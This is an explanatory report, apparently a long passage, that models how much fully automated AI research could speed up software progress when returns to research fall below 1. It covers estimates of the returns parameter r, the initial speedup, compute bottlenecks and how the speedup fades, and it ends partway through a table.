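# How much automated AI research could speed up progress without an intelligence explosion

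## The software feedback loop and the meaning of r below 1

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that years of progress fit into months or less. The idea goes back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines, so an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. That conclusion is doubtful. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can fail if new ideas get harder to find. Automating AI research would then cause a jump in the pace of progress, which could still be very large, followed by a slowdown instead of an explosion. Whether the pace rises or falls after the jump depends mostly on one number, r.

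Companies can improve AI by using more computing power or by improving the software, which covers everything else, including training algorithms, data, fine-tuning and the scaffolding that lets a model use tools. Software improvements feed back into research much faster. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that a company can put an improved AI system back to work on research almost at once, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. Companies have already begun handing research over to AI. According to figures they cite, AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

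Full automation is the point at which AI can do all the work of human AI researchers. Some authors call such AI "ASARA", short for AI Systems for AI R&D Automation. The term doesn't specify how much research labour the AI adds. A company that replaced each researcher with one slightly better AI system would have full automation but hardly any more research labour than before. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, therefore uses a more specific definition, in which 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human researcher and provide 900 times the labour.

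### How the loop works

In a company with fully automated AI research and a fixed stock of chips, the AI researchers might find a way to run the same model on half the computing power. The company could then run twice as many of them to look for the next improvement. Other improvements make each AI researcher smarter or faster. To measure both kinds of improvement on one scale, Davidson and Houlden, in their Forethought paper, count software as doubled when an improvement helps research as much as running twice as many copies would. They acknowledge that converting greater intelligence into an equivalent number of copies takes some guesswork.

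The same discovery can't be made twice, which works against the loop. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the examples of removing duplicated text from training data scraped from the web and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on. Both were among the easy gains that have already been made.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson show how the two forces oppose each other with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). All progress comes in the form of "papers". An AI researcher always writes one paper a month, and papers only reduce the compute needed to run one. At the start, the available chips can run one AI researcher. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. The next doubling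 takes six papers, which the two write in three months. The one after that takes 18, which four AI researchers write in four and a half months.

The table extends this case by one doubling and adds a second case, in which each doubling needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last.

| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed, tripling | Months | Papers needed, growing by half | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
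| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

If the first doubling of efficiency takes two months, and each doubling also doubles the workforce, the time for later doublings depends on how fast the required work grows. If the work also doubles each time, every doubling takes two months. If it triples, each doubling takes one and a half times as long as the one before. If it grows by only half, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the total time never exceeds eight months, however many doublings there are. Taken literally, this means efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. No real system could do this, but this is what "explosive" means in these models.

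In the fading case, the feedback loop still speeds up progress a good deal, though not enough to keep the pace from slowing. If the company kept a single AI researcher and never used its efficiency gains to run more, the 26 papers behind the first three doublings would take 26 months instead of nine and a half.

### Defining r

The returns to software research, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research labour (all the research to date) doubles, with computing power fixed. In the fading case, the running total of papers goes 2, 8, 26, 80, and soon comes close to tripling with each doubling of efficiency. A tripling is about 1.58 doublings, so r is about 1/1.58, or 0.63. In the accelerating case, r is about 1.7. The threshold is 1, where each doubling of software supplies just the extra labour that the next doubling needs. Above 1, each doubling comes sooner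 than the last. Below 1, each comes later, so progress slows from its initial pace, but it continues and can still be fast.

The meaning of r varies between papers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses it for the exponent in the growth equation, where the rate of improvement is proportional to A^r and A is the AI's capability or efficiency. In the simplest model, that exponent equals 1 + λ − β, where λ measures how well research labour adds up when many work at once and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. The returns are the ratio λ/β. Both measures exceed 1 when λ is greater than β, but they differ except when both equal 1. The fading papers example has returns of 0.63 and an exponent of about 0.4. An exponent of 0 still gives linear growth, whereas returns of 0 mean that research produces no improvement. The estimates that follow are all of returns.

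### Estimates of r

Nobody has yet observed fully automated research, so estimates of r use data from past human research. Researchers count how many times software doubled for each doubling of the research effort behind it. If both grew at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates r at 1.4 for computer vision (programs that recognise images), with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Others most often start from this figure. Epoch AI's central estimates for other fields, collected in Eth and Davidson's Forethought report, run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, with linear programming at 1.1 and the data efficiency of reinforcement learning at 1.6. The data behind all these estimates are limited. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards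 a Singularity?* notes that software research rarely has frequent measurements over time. The number of researchers is also a crude measure of research, since the average researcher may have become better or worse over the years.

Estimates like these need adjusting in both directions before they apply to a company with a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper starts with an r of 1.4 and doubles it to 2.8, because more efficient training can produce more capable models as well as cheaper ones. Gains from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding raise it to 4. With fixed chips, the compute available for experiments stops growing, which lowers r to 3, and researchers no longer find new easy improvements at each larger scale of hardware, which lowers it to 1.7. Returns should also worsen by 2030 as software approaches the limit of what given hardware can do, which lowers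 r to 1.2. Davidson and Houlden use 1.2 as their median and give a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 40% chance that r is below 1.

Each step in that chain is a judgement, and the result depends heavily on these judgements. For instance, the doubling for capability is a compromise between toy machine-learning experiments, which suggest a factor of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggest about 2.5. Without the doubling, the same arithmetic gives about 0.6. Eth and Davidson, weighing much the same evidence for Forethought, estimate roughly 1 to 4 while computing power grows and roughly 0.5 to 2 once it stops growing.

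It is unclear how much a fixed supply of chips would slow software progress. Past software gains all came while computing power was growing fast, and perhaps that growth caused much of the improvement. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from scaling up a handful of algorithmic changes that help more at larger scales. A company that cannot scale up would see less of that gain. However, more efficient software reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Small experiments can also sometimes replace large ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. Chan and colleagues read the limited data as ruling out a software-driven explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion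 to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do.

The estimates of r most favourable to an explosion come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI in 2025. Their central estimates, which Chan and colleagues rely on, lie between 1.2 and 1.9 across three subfields of AI. For language models, the most relevant subfield here, even the low end of their range is 1.07. But these figures are also historical, from years when computing power was growing.

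Newer work still does not show whether r is above or below 1. In October 2026 Tadepalli compared growth in the efficiency of AI on fixed tasks, about 2.5-fold a year, with growth in staff at the frontier laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of the first by that of the second gives 1.07, with a range from 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also requires the share of research tasks that AI can do to grow fast enough that the tasks left to humans do not become the bottleneck. Across 200,000 simulated draws, the lower of the two returns has a median of 0.99, and both exceed 1 in 49% of draws. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training, and including them would tend to lower that figure.

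Cunningham and colleagues also put the return to research at roughly 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each about tripled every year. But they use it to ask whether the loop can sustain itself today, while humans still do part of the work. They estimate that it can if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite score of AI ability, raises research productivity by 15%. Engineers at Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points, so this implies a gain of about 9% a point, and the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Because that gain is below 15%, today's loop would fade out, although Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

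The odds of an r below 1 are therefore close to even. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) puts the odds that the software loop alone drives accelerating progress at about 50%, and Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper puts them at about 60%. Every explosion also ends with r below 1, because r has to fall towards 0 as software approaches its effective limits.

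### Three meanings of "size"

The size of a speedup can mean the peak pace of progress, the total improvement, or how long the fast progress lasts. With r below 1 and computing power fixed, the pace peaks just after full automation. The total improvement and the duration depend on how the pace falls after that.

A worked case in Eth and Davidson's Forethought report shows how far apart the three can be. Software doubles in the first month after full automation, and r is 0.7, so each doubling takes 35% longer than the last: 41 days, then 55, 74 and 100. In a bit under a year software becomes about 30 times better. (The case ignores the losses from having many researchers work in parallel. The labour exponent, which measures those losses, changes how fast the pace fades but not where the threshold lies.)

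The peak pace here is one doubling a month. That is a threefold or sixfold speedup, depending on the earlier pace, which differs between sources. The same report estimates that AI efficiency has recently doubled about every six months, while in Davidson and Houlden's Forethought model, software as a whole doubles every three. The length of the speedup depends even more on the earlier pace. If the earlier doubling time was three months, research returns to that pace after about 200 days and four doublings, a 16-fold improvement. If it was six months, the speedup lasts about 20 months and brings seven doublings, a 128-fold improvement, though more than three of those doublings would have happened in that time anyway.

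Total progress is often given in "years of progress", a unit that depends on which period's pace is used as the baseline. Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper uses the pace of 2020 to 2024 and attributes half of the AI progress in that period to software. Achieving three years of total AI progress through software alone therefore takes six years' worth of software progress. Speedups also depend on the date of comparison, because AI systems short of full automation will already have sped up research. If they have made it ten times faster, a thirtyfold speedup over the early 2020s is a threefold speedup over the month before full automation.

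## How much faster research gets at the moment of automation

Full automation raises the pace of research by far less than it raises the amount of labour. In Davidson and Houlden's Forethought paper, 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, replace each researcher, so labour rises 900-fold. In a simple model of research, software progress becomes only about 15 times as fast, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work and share the same chips for their experiments. The initial speedup, f, is the ratio of the new pace to the old, and most estimates of it lie between 5 and 30.

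A 900-fold increase isn't an extreme assumption. Leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at about today's running costs, the chips of one such company could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers.

### From extra labour to extra pace

The model has two inputs, research labour and computing power for experiments. The pace of progress is proportional to

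L^α × C^(1 − α)

where L is labour, C is experiment compute and α is the labour share, which Davidson and Houlden set at 0.5. With C fixed, researchers who thought four times as fast would double the pace. They wouldn't quadruple it, because their experiments would run no faster than before.

Hiring four times as many researchers helps less than making them four times as fast. Much research has to happen in order, since a researcher often needs one result before designing the next experiment. A faster thinker gets through the sequence sooner, while extra colleagues have to wait or work on something less useful. The model allows for this by raising the number of researchers to the power λ, set at 0.6, before counting it as labour. Numbers therefore affect the pace with an exponent of 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, which is the labour exponent, p. The two thirtyfold increases then give

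f = 30^0.5 × 30^0.3 ≈ 5.5 × 2.8 ≈ 15.

The speedup depends heavily on the mix of speed and numbers. The same formula would give a speedup of about 8 if the whole 900-fold increase came from running more AI systems at human speed, and 30 if it all came from faster thinking.

The labour share, α, matters as much. Under this formula, a company that divides its research budget sensibly spends that share of it on people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. With α at one third instead of one half, the speedup falls from 15 times to about 6 times.

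All these figures are for software progress. The other half of recent AI progress came from growth in computing power, so if that growth stopped at the moment of automation, making software progress 15 times as fast would make total AI progress about 7.5 times as fast as before.

### What researchers expect

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) provides other estimates of f, from interviews in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined the same 900-fold increase in labour and estimated how long a given amount of normal AI progress would then take. The table gives each person's answer for the shortest period they considered.

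| Researcher | Normal progress | Time after automation | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3 |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20 |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10 |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3 |

The geometric mean is about 5. Davidson and Houlden double it to get a speedup of 10 for software alone, because they attribute half of AI progress to software. In the interviews, computing power kept growing at its usual rate, so the exact figure would be 9. The result depends heavily on researcher 3, without whom the mean would be about 3.5.

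The answers also combine the initial speedup with later changes in it. Researcher 4 expected ten years of progress to take three or four years, so the speedup would shrink from a factor of 10 to about 3 over the longer period. Researcher 5 expected the speedup to grow, with ten years of progress taking only one or two. The scenario also favored a large speedup, because the company received extra computing power to run its AI researchers on top of its normal supply.

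The interviewers then asked about particular gains, such as experiments without bugs, better experimental design, smaller experiments and better allocation of resources. Multiplying each researcher's gains together gives a geometric mean of 14, or 28 for software. This figure deserves less weight than the direct answers. One researcher's four gains multiply to about 1.5, and another's to at least 400. Most of the gains speed up only the experimental part of a project, and they probably overlap, because a better-designed experiment also has fewer bugs that come from asking the wrong question.

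Davidson and Houlden take another estimate, a factor of 21, from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland 2025), a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*. A researcher who thinks 30 times as fast with the same chips has a thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thinking, so the speedup depends on how well people work with less compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that a tenfold cut in compute would leave researchers working at 40% of their normal pace, and they extrapolate to 22% for a thirtyfold cut. Multiplying 30 by 22% gives a speedup of about 7. They guess that having 30 times as many researchers would multiply this by 3, which gives 21.

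The 40% figure is also partly a judgement. In an informal poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that a tenfold cut in compute would leave them at 60% of their pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% because research at the leading companies uses more compute. Davidson and Houlden describe the finding as "40% slower", which would mean 60% as fast, but they calculated their speedup of 21 using 40% as fast. With 60%, the same method gives a speedup of about 42.

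*Takeoff Forecast* also describes how extra labour can get more out of a fixed stock of chips. Companies now divide their chips among many teams, partly because any one team spends much of its time writing code, which would leave the chips idle. A team with all the company's chips instead of a fifth of them might go only 1.5 times as fast. If AI wrote the code almost instantly, the team could go about five times as fast, so the company could concentrate its chips on the best project. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that concentrating chips in this way would speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They expect a further factor of 1.2 to 2 from running smaller experiments, and about the same from wasting less compute, for example by stopping an experiment as soon as its result is clear.

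After including some smaller effects, they estimate a fivefold speedup from a "superhuman coder", an AI system that matches the best engineers at coding but not the best scientists at choosing experiments. The same method gives a 417-fold speedup for an AI system that matches the best researchers at everything. They reject that figure as too high and settle on 25-fold, relying more on the polls. Davidson and Houlden think the AI systems in their own scenario are closer to the superhuman coder.

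Based on this, Davidson and Houlden choose a range for f of 2 to 32, with a median of 8 and equal probability for each doubling. They err on the low side, partly because earlier AI assistants will already have made some of the easy gains. If software doubled every three months before automation, it would then double about every six weeks with an f of 2, every 11 days with an f of 8 and every three days with an f of 32. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* (2025) gives a similar range of 2 to 20, based on estimates it calls very speculative.

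Professional forecasters seem more doubtful. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked forecasting experts whether, over the next few years, AI could advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Total progress would then be three times as fast as in that period, which is still slower than Davidson and Houlden's median implies. Even in scenarios where AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, the forecasters put the chance at 18%. Such scenarios could still fall short of full automation, so the two estimates don't directly conflict.

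### How much the guesses can support

In an online discussion, a critic of Davidson and Houlden's paper objected that its presentation was too formal for the evidence it had. The critic noted that about half of the inputs to the estimate of f were guesses by five company employees. Readers who see equations and thousands of simulated futures might assume there is more evidence than that.

Davidson replied that the model itself is only four lines of code and that looking at each parameter from several angles makes the estimates more robust. Explicit numbers also let other people see what the assumptions imply and substitute their own. Davidson agreed that lay readers could easily overestimate the evidence, and removed "exactly" from a claim that the paper shows how big an intelligence explosion would be.

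Davidson is right that vaguer guesses wouldn't be better. But combining several methods makes an estimate more robust only if the methods are independent, and these are less independent than they look. The figures of 10 and 28 come from the same five people, whom the interviewers found through their own professional networks and who probably expected faster progress than most researchers do. The 21 depends on a poll of six people and a manual adjustment, and the 15 depends on chosen values of α and λ. The agreement between these figures is weak evidence that f is near 15. It is better evidence that people close to the work expect a severalfold speedup, but one far below 900.

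### The ceiling that experiments may impose

Most of the five interviewees named the time and compute needed for experiments as the main obstacle. One said that experiments were already waiting for chips, so more labour wouldn't produce an enormous speedup. The simple model may understate this problem because its formula assumes that researchers can always make up for scarce compute by thinking harder. Under that assumption, the pace of research rises without limit as labour grows.

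Economists use a more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function, to drop that assumption:

research input = [αL^ρ + (1 − α)C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L and C are measured relative to their levels before automation, and ρ describes how easily one can replace the other. At ρ = 0 the formula reduces to the simple model. When ρ is above 0, labour and compute are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. When ρ is below 0, they are complements, like land and water in growing wheat. A hundred times as much water on the same field doesn't produce much more wheat.

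When labour and compute are complements, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, leaving only the compute term. Since C is still 1, research input cannot exceed (1 − α)^(1/ρ), however many AI researchers the company runs. The table shows this ceiling for α = 0.5 and the speedup from the 900-fold increase in labour, with the penalty for parallel work applied to the number of researchers as before. The elasticity of substitution, σ, equals 1/(1 − ρ).

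| ρ | σ | Ceiling with unlimited labour | Speedup from 900 times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | none | 15 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 | 7.5 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 3.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |

Even mild complementarity, with ρ at −0.2, halves the speedup. At −0.5, the company gains almost nothing from more labour because it is already close to the ceiling. The ceilings in the table leave out the penalty for parallel work. If that penalty applies to research input as a whole, as in the equation Davidson and Houlden simulate, the ceilings drop to 8, 2.3 and 1.5.

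The ceiling rises in proportion to C, so anything that makes experiment compute more productive raises it, including better judgement about which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026), a test that compares the research taste of AI systems with that of human experts, expresses the benefit of better taste as a multiplier on compute. The multiplier has recently doubled with every 4.6 points that AI systems gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with every 15.7 points previously. But the tasks in *TasteVal* each run on a single chip and return quick, clear results, so the gains may not carry over to the much larger experiments at leading companies.

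The people in the Forethought interviews disagreed about how much better research taste could become. One thought competent researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could, because noise in the results limits what anyone can learn from an experiment. Another suspected that a few experiments provide most of the value, in which case finding more of those would help a lot.

They were also unsure how far small experiments can replace large ones. Some techniques work only on large models. Training on human feedback, for example, helps GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not help GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a company that tested it only on small models might have dropped it. Other kinds of research need little compute. One interviewee said that fine-tuning is limited more by talent than by chips, and that AI researchers could also search for better prompts and scaffolding on a large scale. A company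 short of chips would presumably move its AI researchers to such work, so the overall ceiling should be higher than the ceiling on large training experiments.

### A company with slower researchers

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland argue that people who expect compute to prevent a large speedup should consider the reverse case. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total computing power. NormalCorp resembles a future leading AI company, with 4,000 employees and a year to work. SlowCorp has 800 employees, none better than NormalCorp's median researcher, and a week to work. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 world-class researchers and 50 years.

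Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match everything SlowCorp achieves. If less labour slows progress that much, more labour should speed it up by a similar factor, so AutomatedCorp should progress at least 10 times as fast as NormalCorp. Greenblatt's best guess is about 20 times. Chan and colleagues give a shorter version of the argument, noting that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast.

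The guesses fit the simple model well. With its exponents, and ignoring differences in ability, SlowCorp would be about 11 times slower than NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp about 23 times faster. But this fit can't confirm that gains and losses are symmetrical, because the simple model assumes they are. Under the CES formula with ρ at −0.5, SlowCorp would be about 39 times slower than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp would be less than 4 times faster. This formula treats the inputs as complements, so cutting one slows research much more than adding to it speeds research up. Someone who believes in a strict compute bottleneck can therefore agree that SlowCorp would be much slower and still expect little speedup from automation.

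Greenblatt and Lifland discuss this possibility and doubt that it makes a big difference. They point out that the compute used in AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, so research can't depend on compute staying within a narrow range. Companies also can't pay for researchers who think much faster, so nobody chose today's speed of thought as the best match for today's chips. They imagine aliens who have the same computing power as people but think 50 times more slowly. For the aliens, getting researchers who think at human speed would be a great acceleration. Unless there is a specific reason to think that the benefits of speed run out at the human level, people should expect to benefit from faster researchers much as the aliens would.

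This is a good reason not to assume that f is small, but it is weaker because companies choose how many chips to buy. If labour and compute were strong complements, a company would buy roughly as many chips as its researchers could use at whatever speed they happened to think. Aliens who thought 50 times more slowly would have bought fewer chips. For both the aliens and people, the benefits of extra speed could then run out just above their current speed.

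Other details make SlowCorp look worse than slower thinking alone would. A week may be too short to get a project started. SlowCorp also loses its best researchers, who matter most, while AutomatedCorp only raises everyone else to their level. Greenblatt and Lifland allow for the difficulty of coordinating more people by cutting SlowCorp's staff only fivefold and increasing AutomatedCorp's fiftyfold. That correction addresses parallel work but not the question about compute.

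### What company spending reveals

The main attempt to measure whether labour and compute are complements in AI research is Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They collected 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. They estimate σ from how strongly companies shift towards compute when it becomes cheaper relative to researchers' pay, because a company that can easily replace one with the other will shift more. Labour and compute are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

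Compute became much cheaper relative to pay over this period, and the companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. If compute and labour were complements, labour's share should have risen instead, because cheap compute would have left labour as the scarce input. Whitfill and Wu accordingly estimate σ at 2.58. At that value, labour can readily replace compute, and there is no ceiling on the speedup.

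They then repeated the analysis, counting experiments near the scale of the largest models instead of raw compute. These experiments became more expensive, even relative to wages, because the largest models grew faster than chips became cheaper. Yet the companies still shifted spending from labour to these experiments, which suggests that labour can't replace them. The estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from 0, and a σ of 0 would mean that extra labour is useless without more large experiments.

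The disagreement is about whether a researcher needs a certain amount of computing power or a certain number of experiments at the frontier. The history of these companies suggests that AI labour could do without much of the computing power in the first case, but would soon run into a limit in the second.

Neither version is clearly right. The data for raw compute are better, but if raw compute were the correct measure, accounting for the size of the largest models shouldn't change the estimate, and doing so changes it completely. Whitfill and Wu report that the contrast holds up in several checks, such as leaving out 2024 or using only DeepMind. The estimate for frontier experiments does stay near or below 0, but the one for raw compute is less stable. It falls to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different way of calculating compute prices. An estimate of 0.89 implies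 complements, but it is so close to 1 that the ceiling on research input would be over 300.

The data also have a serious gap, because Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute over time. They assumed that every company in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they want to measure. They warn that the frontier estimate in particular could be badly wrong as a result. The ratio itself is also in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%, though the definitions may differ. Using the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but there is little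 reason to think it stayed constant over a decade in which AI companies changed so much.

Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive, which seems fair. Taken literally, a σ of 0 would mean an f of 1, or no speedup from full automation, yet even the most sceptical of the five interviewees expected AI progress to be 1.5 times as fast. A σ of 2.58 would make f larger than the simple model's 15. Companies could narrow the range by publishing how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems, and how that split has changed.

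### Why a compute bottleneck also lowers r

Complementarity shrinks the initial jump and also lowers the returns to software research, r. These returns measure how much further progress each increase in labour brings, so they are proportional to the labour share. That share is always 0.5 in the simple model, but when labour and compute are complements it falls as labour grows, because each additional AI researcher adds less when compute is the scarce input. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about the feedback loop in general, which can sustain itself at first and weaken later as a bottleneck tightens.

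With ρ at −0.2, the 900-fold increase in labour cuts the effective labour share from 0.5 to about 0.25, which halves r. Davidson and Houlden's median r of 1.2 would fall to 0.6, or to below 0.2 with ρ at −0.5. These figures somewhat overstate the loss, because Davidson and Houlden had already lowered their estimate of r to allow for a fixed supply of compute. Still, complementarity mild enough to allow a sevenfold jump could turn an accelerating process into a fading one. In Whitfill and Wu's model, any σ below 1 rules out an explosion unless software improvements become so much easier to find that a constant human workforce could produce an explosion too, which they consider fairly implausible.

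Better software could ease the bottleneck, though, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments as well as for AI researchers. Davidson has argued that if doubling efficiency let the same chips run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments, neither would limit the other. This holds if the company keeps experimenting on models of a given capability, which need less compute each year. But if every experiment has to be as large as the latest training run, and the company uses its efficiency gains to train more capable models, the number of experiments stays the same. The company could stop training more capable models for a while and use the efficiency gains to run more experiments instead. The initial jump in research speed would be no larger, since it happens before the software has improved, but the pace would fall more slowly afterwards.

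## How the speedup fades when computing power is fixed

If r is below 1 and no new chips are added, the pace of research falls from its initial peak, steeply at first and then more gently. The length of the fast period depends on r, the size of the initial jump, and the labour exponent p, for which there is hardly any evidence.

### Deriving the formula

In Davidson and Houlden's Forethought model, with compute fixed, the growth rate of software, g, is proportional to

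L^p × S^(−β)

where L is labour, S is the level of software and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Before automation, the company can increase L only by hiring people. After full automation, L is proportional to S, because software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same chips. If S equals 1 at the moment of full automation and g₀ is the growth rate just afterwards, then

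g = g₀ × S^(p − β)

Each doubling of software multiplies the pace by 2^p, because there is more labour, and divides it by 2^β, because the next improvements are harder. In this model r equals p/β, so β equals p/r. Substituting that into the equation gives

g = g₀ × S^(−δ), where δ = p(1/r − 1)

The fade exponent, δ, is above zero whenever r is below 1. In the doubling-by-doubling version of the model, which Davidson and Houlden simulate, each doubling of software takes 2^δ times as long as the one before. If r is 0.7 and p is 0.3, for instance, δ is about 0.13, so each doubling takes 9% longer than the last.

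So far the formula gives the pace at each level of software. To get the pace at each moment, note that g falls by about δ percent whenever software improves by 1%. Since software improves at the rate g, the pace falls at the proportional rate δg, and dg/dt = −δg². This means that 1/g rises steadily, by δ per unit of time, so

g(t) = g₀ / (1 + δg₀t)

The pace therefore eventually falls in proportion to 1/t. The company works through the easy ideas quickly at first, so the pace drops quickly. As progress slows, ideas get harder more slowly, so the pace also falls more slowly. The pace first halves after a time of 1/(δg₀). The next halving takes twice as long, and the one after that takes four times as long.

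If the first halving takes four months, the pace falls to a quarter of its initial level after 12 months and to an eighth after 28. Under an exponential decline, the pace would keep halving every four months and would be less than a hundredth of its initial level after 28 months.

Ord describes the same kind of growth in terms of the software itself, which improves as a power of time. With δ at 0.5, for example, S eventually grows with the square of time. That is slower than any exponential, but it never stops, and the total gain can be very large even though the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

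Discoveries vary in size and come at unpredictable times, which a smooth formula leaves out. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) study a version of the feedback loop in which ideas arrive at random and improve software by random amounts. The threshold stays at r = 1. In their model, an explosion is certain if r is above 1 and impossible if r is 1 or less, however the sizes of ideas are distributed. A lucky run of large discoveries could delay the fade, but it couldn't cause an explosion unless it also changed r.

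Even when r is below 1, the feedback loop slows the fade considerably. Tadepalli compares efficiency gains to population growth, because they let the company run more AI researchers. If the company's software improved only in ways that added no research labour, L would stay fixed and the fade exponent would be β instead of β − p. With r at 0.7 and p at 0.3, that is 0.43 instead of 0.13, so the pace would first halve in less than a third of the time.

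### Why r alone doesn't determine the fade

Eth and Davidson's Forethought report works through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. The case ignores the losses from parallel work, so p is 1 and δ is 0.43. By the formula, each doubling should then take 2^0.43, or about 1.35, times as long as the last, which matches the 35% increase in the report.

Eth and Davidson very roughly compare the resulting 30-fold gain in just under a year with how much leading AI systems now improve in a year from better software, better hardware and higher spending combined. The following year would bring only about a fourfold improvement.

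If p is 0.3, the central value in Davidson and Houlden's paper, each doubling takes only 9% longer than the last. With the same r and the same starting pace of one doubling a month, the pace first halves after 11 months, compared with a little over three when p is 1. Software becomes nearly 290 times better in the first year, instead of about 35 times.

Progress is faster when extra researchers are less useful because r is a ratio, so keeping it at 0.7 while lowering p means lowering β as well. With p at 1, each doubling of software doubles the pace through extra labour but makes further improvement 2.7 times as hard. With p at 0.3, the extra labour raises the pace by only 23%, but further improvement becomes only 35% harder. The two effects are closer in size, so progress slows less with each doubling.

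This matters because we can estimate the ratio of p to β from the historical data used for most estimates of r, but not the size of either one. Two people could agree that r is 0.7 and still disagree about whether the fast period will last a few months or a year.

Davidson and Houlden use a central value of 0.3 for p, with a range of 0.15 to 0.6. The central value includes a penalty for parallel work, for which they say they know of no good evidence. With r at 0.7, each doubling would take about 5% longer than the last if p is 0.15 and about 20% longer if p is 0.6.

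A smaller p also means a smaller initial jump. Running 30 times as many AI researchers multiplies the pace by 7.7 if p is 0.6, by 2.8 if p is 0.3 and by 1.7 if p is 0.15. Someone who thinks that large numbers of researchers mostly get in each other's way should expect a smaller speedup that lasts longer. Davidson and Houlden's simulation treats the size of the jump and p as separate inputs, so some of its scenarios combine a large jump with a small p. That combination is possible, but most of the jump would have to come from AI researchers thinking faster or better.

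The phrase "one doubling a month" is slightly ambiguous. Li and colleagues point out that a doubling time calculated from the current pace differs from the time the next doubling takes, because the pace changes along the way. If progress is slowing, as in Eth and Davidson's case, the next doubling takes longer. A starting pace of one doubling a month would make their first doubling take 35 days, which is why the 35-fold figure is a little lower than their own doubling times suggest. If progress is accelerating, the next doubling comes sooner. In Li and colleagues' example, with a doubling time of 4.5 months, the choice of definition moves the date of the explosion from about 17 months after the start to 19.

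### How soon the pace halves

The table uses Davidson and Houlden's central values for everything except r: p is 0.3, software doubled every three months before automation, and the initial speedup is 8. At first, software therefore doubles about every 11 days. The figures are new calculations from their model, not results from their paper.

| r | Fade exponent, δ | Extra time for each doubling | Months until the pace first halves | Software speedup after one year | Months until software is back to its old pace |
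|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.45 | 37% | 1.2 | 0.7 | 8 |
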